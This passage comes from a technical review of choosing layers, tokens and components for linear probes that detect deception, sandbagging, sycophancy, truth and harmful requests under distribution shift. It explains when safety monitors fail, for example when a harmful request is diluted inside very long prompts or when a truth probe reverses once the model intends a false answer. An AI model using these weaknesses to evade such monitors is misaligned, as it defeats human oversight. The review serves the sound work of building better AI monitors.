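| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 | 0.869 |

The second insider-trading set was uninformative, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it.

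The high scores in the last column show that the layer contained the information the probe needed, and a probe trained only on source labels recovered most of it when restricted to a suitable subset of components. But the ordinary source probe relied most on other components. Choosing components by their weight in that probe transferred no better than using all of them, and choosing those with the most variance helped only on the easy set.

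To choose a subset without target data, Yoo and Skapars had a language model look at the source examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe the contrast, and rate from 1 to 10 how well it should generalise. They ran this twice and kept the 19 components that got the highest rating awarded both times. This closed 78% of the gap to the best subset on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging, where the detector was still weak at 0.662.

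Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because earlier work had found the best transfer between domains there, but an ordinary probe still scored 0.606 on sandbagging. Choosing a good layer is therefore not enough to ensure good transfer. Restricting the directions a probe can use might make up for a bad layer. In the constructed example, dropping the second number from the late layer's activations raises accuracy on the reversed target data from 8% to 98%, the same as for the middle layer. If real late layers behave like that, depth would matter much less once the directions were well chosen. Yoo and Skapars tested only one layer, so how their method performs at other locations remains unknown.

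Changing the source data also changes the probe's direction, and it may have more effect than changing the layer. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt used to generate the training examples explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, far more than the layer did. The prompt determines what besides honesty differs between the honest and deceptive examples, and so which other features the probe can learn to predict the labels.

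## How can a layer be chosen without labels from the target data?

Someone building a probe without target labels can choose a layer by a rule of thumb, by scores on the source data, or by experiments on the model. None of these is reliable in general, because each assumes something about the target data that can't be checked with the source data.

The two-feature example from the discussion of late layers is a convenient test, because the correct layer is clear. Its middle layer represents the truth strongly and the model's intended answer weakly. Its late layer represents both strongly, but the intended answer more so. If true statements score $m$ on average and false ones $-m$, with noise of standard deviation 1, the gap between a random true score and a random false one averages $2m$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,m)$, where $\Phi(z)$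 is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$:

| Layer | AUROC on source data | AUROC when the model always intends the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Middle | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Late | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The builder sees only the first column of scores.

### A fixed depth

The simplest method is to choose a depth in advance. This requires training only one probe, instead of one per layer, and uses no data beyond the labelled source examples that train it. Galatolo and Beloucif describe their range of one half to two thirds of depth as an "informed" guess to use in place of a validation set. In an 80-layer model, this range covers layers 40 to 53.

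Choosing a layer at a fixed fraction of a model's depth assumes that the useful layers lie at about the same fraction in every model and for every task. In the ProbeDrift sweep of six models, probes trained on other tasks had an average prediction-rejection ratio of 0.20 at the middle layer and 0.05 at the last layer. Choosing each model's best layer, which requires the target labels, gave an average of 0.25. The middle layer therefore achieved about three quarters of the possible gain over the last layer, and more than half of the shortfall came from one model, Qwen-2.5-3B.

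Probing at a fixed depth fails when the task or the model is unusual. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes can hardly decode simple sums at layer 12, which is in the middle third. In Llama-2-70B-chat, many probes on attention heads already gave reversed predictions well before the middle layer when the prompt changed from honest to lying. Because a fixed depth is chosen without looking at the data, it also gives no warning of these failures.

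### The best score on held-out source data

The most common method is a layer sweep on the source data, followed by choosing the layer with the highest score. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, applied it to three behaviours of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness that a conversation has high stakes. They proceeded as follows:

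1. Collect pairs of labelled examples, one with the behaviour and one without.
2. Split them into five parts, keeping both members of a pair together so that no probe is tested on the partner of a training example.
3. At each of the 32 layers, fit a difference-in-means probe on four parts and measure its AUROC on the fifth. Repeat until each part has served once as the test, and average the five scores.
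4. Take the earliest layer with the highest average.

They then trained five types of probe at the chosen layer and tested them on different data, with these results:

| Behaviour | Chosen layer | Cross-validated AUROC | Best probe, held-out source data | Best probe, shifted data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.722 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 0.996 | 0.774 |
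| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The deception score combines two test sets with very different results. In one, as in the training data, only the system prompt made an answer deceptive, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In the other, the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed, and the best probe scored 0.706.

For deception, the choice of layer depended on very small differences in cross-validated AUROC, which was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 because it was the first to reach exactly 1.000. They tested the probes on shifted data only at the chosen layers, so their results don't show whether another layer in that range would have transferred better.

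Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their probes did worse than those in earlier studies because those studies used 70B models, but model size can't easily explain a gap this large. On the same set of real conversations, an attention probe in an earlier 70B study got an AUROC of about 0.96, against 0.755 for theirs. They cite that study's finding that the same probe improved only from 0.887 to 0.916 between an 8B and a 70B model. The probe in the 70B study also read a relatively shallower layer, at 39% of depth instead of 62.5%, chosen by cross-validated accuracy on the same training data. The layer may have contributed to the gap, but so may other differences in the set-up.

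In the two-feature example, the late layer has the best source score but an AUROC of 0.02 on the target data. Choosing the layer with the best source score fails here because it assumes that whatever makes a layer good on the source data also makes it good on the target data. If the held-out set is small, the middle layer might also score 1.00 by luck, and choosing the earliest of the tied layers would then avoid the late layer.

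The assumption is safer for contrast-consistent search and contrastive representation clustering, the two unsupervised methods whose source scores predicted transfer in the quirky models. However, their probes are weaker. On Bob's hard questions, Mallen and colleagues recovered 54% of the performance gap with each method, compared with 75% for logistic regression on contrast pairs.

### What the best source layer lost on new code

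*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested choosing the layer using only the source data. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. Logistic-regression probes read the model's activation just before it answered. One set of probes predicted whether the program would pass its tests, and another predicted whether the model's own verdict was right.

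The researchers trained a probe at every layer on 512 examples per class and chose the layer on source data. They then changed either the programming language, keeping the same problems in Python, C++ or Java, or the benchmark. LiveCodeBench has competition-style puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. These are the probes' AUROCs:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench, held out | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench |
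| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program passes its tests | Qwen3-Coder | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.844 | 0.656 |
| Program passes its tests | gpt-oss | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.793 | 0.575 |
| Model's verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.480 |
| Model's verdict is right | gpt-oss | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.478 |

The probes' AUROC fell by between 0.09 and 0.17 on a new language. The losses in the last column come partly from BigCodeBench being harder for every probe. A probe trained on BigCodeBench predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's programs were correct with an AUROC of only 0.688, which was 0.03 higher than the probe trained on LiveCodeBench. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the gap was 0.16 (0.639 versus 0.480). For gpt-oss's verdicts, even a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.507, barely above chance, so there was almost no signal to transfer.

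A better layer would probably not have recovered all the lost performance. Campos and colleagues also trained probes on only six directions per layer, which they found by copying part of one program's activation into the run for another and learning which part carried the verdict across. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the six-direction probe scored 0.758 on the source languages and the full probe 0.761. On new languages, the six-direction probe scored 0.728 and the full probe 0.668. In 13 of 18 comparisons, most of the six-direction probes, which covered several layers, beat the full probe even at its best layer for the new language. As in Yoo and Skapars's work on deception probes, restricting the directions gave an improvement that changing layers could not. This advantage did not appear in gpt-oss.

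A layer can also get a high source score for the wrong reason. The AUROCs above compare programs written for different problems, so a probe can do well by recognising problems that the model usually fails. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every method's AUROC for program correctness on new languages fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. A layer chosen by its AUROC across different problems may therefore best represent how hard a problem is, rather than whether a program is correct.

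### The earliest informative layer

Mallen and colleagues expected source scores to be a poor guide among the layers that contain the answer, so they used the scores only to rule out layers that don't. Their rule takes the earliest layer in the set

$$\mathcal{I} = \{\,l : \text{AUROC}_l - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)\,\}$$

where $\text{AUROC}_l$ is the score of the probe at layer $l$ on held-out source examples and $\text{AUROC}_{\max}$ is the highest such score. The builder runs a layer sweep, finds the best score, works out the threshold and moves up from the first layer until a score reaches it. If no layer qualifies, the rule falls back on the middle layer, which is $\lfloor L/2 \rfloor$ in a model with $L$ layers.

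In the two-feature example, the best score is 1.00, so the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975. The early layer's score of 0.66 is below the threshold and the middle layer's 0.998 is above it, so the rule selects the middle layer, even though the late layer scores slightly higher.

The fallback rarely applies, because the best layer meets the threshold whenever its AUROC is at least 0.5. It is needed only if every layer scores below 0.5, or if the AUROC is undefined because all the examples have the same label. The AUROC is undefined for the easy quarter of Mallen and colleagues' population data, where every example is true.

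The threshold allows a layer to score below the best layer by up to 5% of the best layer's lead over chance. This margin is 0.025 when the best score is 1.00 but only 0.01 when the best score is 0.70. On a few hundred held-out examples, noise in the scores would easily exceed 0.01, so the rule is much less stable for properties that probes detect weakly.

Mallen and colleagues proposed the rule after seeing that middle layers transferred better than later ones in their experiments. The rule chooses a layer for each probe without using target labels, but its evaluation includes the target results that motivated it. The recovery of 75% of the gap is therefore not a fully independent test of the rule.

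The rule assumes that truth becomes readable before the feature that competes with it. This assumption fails for plain factual statements, because polarity dominates in the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes on such statements are almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. The best score is close to 1.00, which puts the threshold at about 0.975, so the rule would probably select layer 4 or one next to it. There, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

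This is an inference from the published scores, since Poulis and colleagues did not apply the rule. The exact layer could be slightly different, but the reversal lasts from layer 4 to layer 10, so a slightly higher layer would not help. Marks and Tegmark's plots in *The Geometry of Truth* suggest that the same would happen in LLaMA-2-13B.

Choosing the layer with the best source score does not prevent reversal either. Vicidomini's probe came from the layer that did best on plain statements, and its predictions were also reversed on negated ones.

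### Holding out whole source domains

A builder with labelled data from several domains can test transfer among them. The usual way of combining domains doesn't do this. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, worked with six question-answering datasets and treated each in turn as the target. They split each of the other five into 70% for fitting and 30% for validation, fitted a difference-in-means probe at every candidate layer, and chose the layer with the highest average validation score:

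$$l^* = \arg\max_l \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}_l(s \to s)$$

Here $S$ is the number of source domains, and $s \to s$ means that the training and validation examples both come from domain $s$. The method uses no target labels, and averaging makes the choice depend less on the quirks of any one dataset, but every score in the average is still in-distribution.

A stricter version trains the probe on all source domains but one and tests it on the one left out:

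$$l^* = \arg\max_l \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}_l(\text{all but } s \to s)$$

Plain and negated statements, treated as two source domains, show how the average score within domains can differ from the average across domains. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity direction is much stronger than the general truth direction. A probe trained and tested on plain statements does well there, and the formula for the two directions implies the same for negated statements. The average within domains is therefore high, which makes layer 7 look like a good choice. But a probe trained on one kind of statement and tested on the other gives reversed predictions, so the average across domains is close to 0. At layer 16, where the general direction is stronger, both averages should be high.

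ProbeDrift also suggests that scores across datasets separate the layers more clearly than in-distribution scores do. For Llama-3.1-8B, leave-one-out scores fell much further between the middle layer and the last than in-distribution scores did. Stacey and colleagues measured this on the final test data, but someone building a probe could compute the same kind of score from the source datasets alone.

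Holding out domains works only if the misleading feature behaves differently in at least some of the source domains. If a model answers honestly in every labeled domain, the truth and the intended answer always agree in the source data. The late layer of the two-feature example would then score 1.00 on each left-out domain, and the builder would choose it. One small dataset in which the model answers falsely on questions people can check would be more useful than a dozen datasets of honest answers, which can't show which layers will fail when the model lies.

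### The ratio of between-class to within-class variance

Some studies skip the probe and measure how far apart the classes lie. With equal numbers of true and false examples and $d$ dimensions, one version of the measure is

$$R_l = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(\mu_{\text{true},j}-\mu_{\text{false},j})^2/4}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\mu_{\text{true},j}$ and $\mu_{\text{false},j}$ are the two class averages in dimension $j$, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance within a class. The numerator is the variance between the class averages. The builder computes $R_l$ from the source labels at every layer and takes the layer with the highest value. Bao and colleagues picked their layers by separation relative to spread in this way.

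The ratio needs no optimisation and, unlike AUROC, has no upper limit. Two layers with an AUROC of 1.00 can have quite different ratios, so the ratio can break the ties that make source scores uninformative.

But the ratio may break ties in favour of the wrong layer. In the two-feature example, it is 0.045 at the early layer, 2.1 at the middle layer and 6.5 at the late layer. The late layer has the highest ratio because the intended answer adds to the separation, and nothing in the source data distinguishes its contribution from that of the truth.

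The same thing can happen with polarity. On plain statements, the general truth direction and the polarity direction both separate the classes, so the ratio is high at layers where their combined effect is strong. The layer that Bao and colleagues chose for Llama-3.1-8B was close to the one where the two directions are equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer where the ratio peaks also changes with the task.

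### Finding a layer that the model uses

Marks and Tegmark found their layer by causal patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. It needs no trained probe, only pairs of prompts with opposite truth values and a model that can judge them. In their example, the prompt gives two statements with correct verdicts and then a third statement, that Chicago is in Canada, for the model to judge. Changing "Chicago" to "Toronto" makes the third statement true. They then did the following:

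1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and store the activation at every token and layer.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but replace one activation with the stored one from the same token and layer, and let the later layers continue as usual.
3. Record $\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$ for the model's verdict.
4. Repeat for every token and layer. A large value means that the activation has a strong influence on the verdict.

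In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations strongly influenced the model's output: those at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the last token of the prompt, where the activations already encode the word the model is about to produce. Marks and Tegmark used the group at the end of the statement, where information about the whole sentence is available before the model has to answer. They read it at its deepest layer, layer 15 of 40. Their plots looked much the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers, so the exact choice mattered little for them.

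Choosing a layer by patching assumes that truth probes transfer from the layers that influence the model's verdict. But a layer can influence the verdict because it holds the answer the model is going to give, and a probe there may follow that answer rather than the truth when the model lies. Excluding the last token of the prompt reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Evidence is mixed on whether influential layers are good layers to probe. Bajwa and Poesio also searched for the five consecutive layers where adding a probe's direction most changed the model's own judgement of whether a behaviour was present. For deception, these were layers 11 to 15, which include the layer chosen for detection. For high stakes and sycophancy, they were layers 6 to 10, about ten layers before the detection layer. Bajwa and Poesio did not test probes from those earlier layers on shifted data, so those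 probes might have transferred better.

Campos and colleagues give clearer evidence that the layers with the most influence over a model's verdict may not be the best for predicting whether the verdict is right. At each layer where they learned the six directions, they measured how often copying them from one program to another gave the intended verdict. In gpt-oss, this worked 91% to 95% of the time at layers 17 to 21, but probes on the same directions had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than probes on six random directions. At layers 11 and 13, copying worked only 54% to 64% of the time, but the AUROCs were 0.56 to 0.68. In Qwen3-Coder, the layers with the strongest influence were still useful for probes. Campos and colleagues chose their layers by held-out prediction scores rather than by influence.

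### Comparing the methods on the same data

Suresh and colleagues come close to directly comparing two of these choices. In four of their five models, the layer that scored best on the source data beat the last layer, but only by roughly 3 to 4%.

Their comparison doesn't cover the earliest informative layer, but the published ProbeDrift sweep of Llama-3.1-8B allows a rough check. The prediction-rejection ratio is 0 for a random ranking, so the equivalent threshold is 95% of the best in-distribution score, or 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.56. Layer 8 scores 0.49 and layer 12 scores 0.58, so layer 12 is the earliest tested layer that meets the threshold.

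| Method | Layer | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, other task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle layer | 16 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Best in-distribution score | 16 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Earliest informative layer | 12 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Last layer | 32 | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

On these data, probing the earliest informative layer works worse than the two methods that use the middle of the model. Its advantage in the quirky models came from avoiding late layers that follow a false answer. In ProbeDrift, where nobody has made the model lie, choosing an early layer only lowers performance.

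This comparison used one model, mostly one random seed and every fourth layer, so a full sweep might give a different result. Layer 16's in-distribution score was also only narrowly higher than layer 12's. If layer 12 had scored higher, both methods would have chosen that worse layer.

### Why the oracle layer overstates transfer

When a study tests every layer on the target data and reports the best score, a builder should not expect to match it, partly because luck inflates the highest score. Suppose that all 32 layers of a model transfer equally well, with a true AUROC of 0.80, and that the test set measures each one with an error of standard deviation 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 measurements averages about 0.86. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations and all layers are tested on the same examples, so their errors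 are correlated. The inflation grows with the number of layers tested and shrinks with the size of the test set.

The rest of the excess is real. One layer may transfer better than the others, but a builder without target labels can't tell which. The 0.05 gap between the middle layer and the best layer in ProbeDrift's six models is a mixture of both effects.

Researchers avoid the problem by choosing the layer before they look at the target results. Bajwa and Poesio chose it using training data. Li and colleagues used only labelled source data, then kept the same layer for every experiment on a given model and target. Campos and colleagues also corrected their in-distribution scores, which the same luck can inflate if the same examples are used to choose the layer and measure its score. They chose the layer using four fifths of the problems, measured its score on the remaining fifth, and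 repeated this over 20 random splits. For shifted data, they chose the layer using all the in-distribution examples.

A comparison between methods can still be uneven if one method has more layers to choose from. Campos and colleagues chose from 25 to 49 layers for the ordinary probe, but only 4 to 7 for the probes on six directions, because finding the directions takes several hours of computing per layer. They note that the wider choice could help or hurt on shifted data, since the layer that works best in-distribution may not transfer.

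### Using a few target labels to choose the layer

A builder who can label too few target examples to train a probe can still use them to help choose the layer. Uselis and Oh used labeled target images to choose the layers of their image classifiers, then measured the final score on other target images. When a dataset had no separate validation set, they split its test set in half to create one. Scoring on separate images removes the inflation from picking a layer that did well by chance, but the results still depend on target labels.

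In Uselis and Oh's experiments, the best layer varied between datasets, so no single layer fixed in advance would have achieved all of the large gains over the last layer. But choosing the layer with target labels can improve very little on a sensible fixed choice. On the Waterbirds photographs, a probe one layer before the last scored 86.7%, and the layer chosen with target labels scored 87.1%. Uselis and Oh also used the labelled target images to choose the probes' training settings, so even this difference may not come from the layer.

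Their validation sets were full-sized, so the results don't show how well a few labels would work. A calculation from the two-feature example suggests that a few are enough to avoid the worst layers. In that example, the late probe classifies 8% of the target statements correctly and the middle probe 97%. With five labelled target statements, the late probe has less than a 1% chance of getting at least three right, while the middle probe almost always does.

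Telling two reasonable layers apart takes many more labels. If one probe is right 80% of the time and another 75%, and their errors are independent, the difference measured on 100 labelled examples has a standard error of about 6 points, larger than the real difference of 5. Probes at nearby layers tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the comparison more precise, but 20 labels would still be too few to tell which layer is better.

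Li and colleagues used a small number of target labels to combine detectors. They trained one detector per source domain, all at a layer chosen on source data, and used the labelled target questions to train another detector and to set each detector's weight. With 25 target questions, the combination detected hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B with an AUROC of 0.826, against 0.741 for a detector trained on the target questions alone. Each question had three wordings and five responses per wording, so the 25 questions supplied 375 labelled responses. Li and colleagues didn't use any of these labels to choose the layer, so their results don't show whether doing so would have helped more.

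## Do the token, the component and the number of layers read matter too?

The choice of token also affects transfer. In ProbeDrift, which allows a direct comparison, it matters less than the choice of layer. On very long prompts, how a probe combines tokens can determine whether it works at all. Most of the evidence on components and on reading several layers comes from in-distribution tests.

### Which tokens to read

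A truth probe usually reads the final full stop of a ready-made statement. When the model writes its own answer, the probe can read the answer's last token, the average over all the answer's tokens, or the last token of the prompt. Stacey and colleagues compared six options at the middle layer on the smaller version of ProbeDrift. The scores below are prediction-rejection ratios averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The last row gives the final layer for comparison.

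| What the probe reads | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, other task | Average of the two shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Last answer token | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Random answer token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Last prompt token | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Average of prompt tokens | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
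| Average of all tokens | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Average of answer tokens, final layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.06 |

Reading the last answer token instead of the average over the answer tokens lowers the score under distribution shift by 0.07, and reading the final layer instead of the middle one lowers it by 0.21. In-distribution, the same changes lower it by 0.01 and 0.06, so a test on source data would show almost no advantage for the average.

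Reading the last answer token instead of the average lowered scores only when the probe was trained on other tasks. Over all six models in the layer sweep, both scored 0.27 in the leave-one-out setting, but after training on other tasks the average scored 0.20 and the last token 0.08. The average scored higher in every model in that second setting, though only by 0.01 in Falcon.

A probe on a random answer token scores 0.15 lower than a probe on the last answer token in-distribution, but 0.11 higher when both are trained on another task. One possible reason is that the activation at the last token also reflects how the answer ends and what the model is likely to write next, which differ between a two-word answer and a news summary. Stacey and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

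Averaging also seems to help only when answers are short. On PubmedQA, whose answers are long, all six options scored between −0.12 and 0.01 under shift. The evidence against including prompt tokens depends partly on the grader. When GPT-5 graded Llama's answers, averaging over all tokens scored 0.36 after training on other tasks, about the same as using answer tokens alone (0.35). In-distribution, however, it scored much lower than using answer tokens alone (0.40 against 0.61).

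### Short prompts in training, long prompts in use

Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts, then tested whether they could find cyberattack requests in very long ones. The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code from software repositories, and the long attacks place a harmful request before, after or inside similar code.

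Every probe reads the same layer, halfway through the model. It scores each token and then needs a rule for turning all the scores into one. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens. Kramár and colleagues compared these rules, among others:

- The **mean** is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$.
- **Attention** gives each token a second learned score $u_j$ and computes the weighted average $\sum_j e^{u_j} s_j / \sum_j e^{u_j}$.
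- **MultiMax** takes the highest $s_j$ in the prompt.
- An **exponential moving average** runs through the prompt, setting $E_j = 0.5\,s_j + 0.5\,E_{j-1}$, and the probe takes the highest $E_j$.
- **Rolling attention** computes the attention average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest window.

(The attention and MultiMax probes also use several sets of learned weights, called heads, and pass each activation through a small neural network first.)

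Averaging the token scores can miss an attack in a long prompt because the other tokens outweigh it. Suppose an attack takes up 500 tokens that score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the cut-off is 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the mean is 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the mean is −0.997, so the probe misses the attack.

This still happens with attention weighting, but only in longer prompts. If $u_j$ is 5 for the attack tokens and 0 for the others, each attack token counts about 148 times as much as any other token, and the attack gets 99% of the weight in the short prompt. In the long prompt, the 899,500 other tokens reduce the attack's share to 8%, and the score drops to −0.62.

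The highest score is still 4 however long the prompt is, but taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cut-off. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. Averaging scores over ten tokens before taking the maximum removes some of this noise without diluting the attack across the whole prompt.

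The measured error rates follow this pattern:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

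The two linear probes are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine scores at test time. That difference cuts the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, but it also causes many more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting causes too many false alarms on long prompts, but their figures show missed attacks instead, as dilution predicts.

These rates depend on cut-offs set without any long prompts, so some of the misses may come from a cut-off unsuited to them rather than from a worse ranking. Measuring AUROC on the long prompts would show whether the ranking is worse.

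Training on long prompts also solves most of the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The rolling attention probe does nearly as well without seeing a long prompt in training. It helps much less with other shifts, and still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

Kramár and colleagues also tested several of these rules with Gemma-2-9B on open datasets, where the training and test data were of the same kind. The median AUROC was 0.983 for attention and 0.979 for both MultiMax and rolling attention. Someone choosing a rule from these results alone would have picked attention, which missed 88% of the long attacks.

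Every Gemini probe used the same layer, so the study can't show whether a probe on another layer would have done better on long prompts. It did find that a probe halfway through the model can fail almost completely for a reason unrelated to depth.

### The component within a layer

Instead of the residual stream, a probe can read the update from a layer's attention or from its feedforward network, or it can read inside the feedforward network. In its simplest form, that network works in two steps:

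$$z_l = \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\, x_l), \qquad m_l = W_{\text{down}}\, z_l$$

The first matrix, $W_{\text{up}}$, expands the incoming vector $x_l$ into a longer one, and $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The second matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, shrinks the result $z_l$ back to the size of the residual stream. "Feedforward activations" usually means $z_l$.

The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, including surface features that can mislead a probe. A single update to the stream leaves out much of this, but it may also leave out information about truth if an earlier layer had already computed it.

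Odonnat and colleagues found that the best component to probe in vision transformers depends on how much the new pictures differ from the pretraining data. Probes on the feedforward activations did best when the difference was large, and probes on the normalised output of attention did best when it was small. Probes on the residual stream after the layer did not do best in either case.

Each probe learned from labelled examples of the new dataset, so the result shows which component still holds usable information on unfamiliar data, but not which component gives a probe that transfers from its training data to different data. The same limit applies to the gains from other components in the tests of language models.

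ProbeDrift partly tests whether the component matters in language models under a real change of dataset. Stacey and colleagues trained some probes on attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones. Probes on the weights for a single token scored 0.54 in-distribution and 0.21 on average under the two shifts. Probes on the middle layer's residual stream scored higher (0.58 and 0.27), while those on the final layer's scored slightly lower in-distribution (0.52) and much lower under shift (0.06). Attention weights are not the vectors that attention adds to the stream, so these results are only weak evidence about probes on $a_l$ or $m_l$.

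Cappelli argues in a forum post that safety probes should read the feedforward output 40% to 70% of the way through the model. The argument rests on the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between their average activations. At layer 16 of Phi-3 Mini, this separation was 0.063 in the residual stream and 0.392 in the feedforward output.

A larger value on this measure need not mean a better probe. For example, the separation is 0.02 if the two class averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1), but 1 if they are (1, 1) and (1, −1). In both cases the averages differ by 2 in the second number, so with equal noise a linear probe separates the classes equally well. The residual stream may score low simply because all its activations share a large common part.

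The default test set also has only eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, such as "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I bake a cake?", with no held-out or shifted data. The published script reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the comparison with the feedforward output. The post justifies running a proper test, but it isn't enough evidence for moving a probe.

### Reading several layers at once

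Someone who doesn't know which layer will transfer could read several. In the two-feature example from the discussion of late layers, when the model always intends the wrong answer, the middle-layer probe is right 97% of the time and the late-layer probe is right 8% of the time, so reading both layers might be more accurate than reading only the late one.

If the two probes' noise is independent, averaging their scores gives 62% accuracy on the new data, which is much better than using the late layer alone but much worse than using the middle layer alone. Training a single difference-in-means probe on both layers joined gives only 38%, because it puts more weight on the late layer, where the source classes are further apart. Both combinations are almost always right on source data.

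**LayerMix**, a method from *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, averages separate probes:

1. Train a logistic regression at every layer and score it by five-fold cross-validation on the labelled data.
2. Keep the $K$ layers with the highest scores, with $K = 5$ by default.
3. Train one probe on each of these layers, using all the training data.
4. Average the five predicted probabilities.

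The chosen layers tend to be neighbours. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA they were layers 17 to 21, out of 28. Averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, the in-distribution AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

LayerMix matches the best single layer without anyone having to identify that layer, but a good guess at the layer comes within 0.013 of the best. The paper calls the best single layer the "oracle", but this layer is the best for data of the same kind, not necessarily for new data.

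The paper doesn't test LayerMix under a distribution shift, and its single-layer results are discouraging. Difference-in-means directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, while those from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a similarity of 0.85. Even after adapting to 500 examples from the target dataset, Mistral-7B probes averaged 0.703 on it, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset.

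A direction fitted on TruthfulQA's ready-made answers also did no better than guessing on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself (0.477). Averaging helps when the probes make different mistakes, but probes on five neighbouring layers that have all learned the same dataset-specific direction would mostly make the same ones.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, did test a shift. Their probes combine the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combine the layers' vectors into a single vector for a linear classifier. They compared three ways of combining: plain pooling (a mean or maximum), a small gate that learns a weight for each item, and a larger self-attention module with about 35 million parameters.

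All the probes in the table below read Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and were tested on detecting toxic prompts in the ToxicChat dataset. Some were trained on ToxicChat itself and others on WildGuardMix, a different safety dataset. The score is F1 in percent, which is high only if the probe catches most toxic prompts and most of the prompts it flags are toxic.

| Way of combining | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix | Loss |
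| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain pooling | 73.5 | 53.3 | 20.2 |
| Learned gate | 80.5 | 64.8 | 15.7 |
| Self-attention | 84.5 | 72.9 | 11.6 |

Self-attention's lead over plain pooling grows from 11 points in-distribution to almost 20 under the shift. Unlike in the LayerMix comparison, the gain here is on new data. All three probes read every layer, so the gain comes from learning how to combine tokens and layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro did not train the same probe on one layer, so their results can't separate the value of extra layers from that of better token pooling. They also tested two mixture-of-experts models, but only in-distribution.

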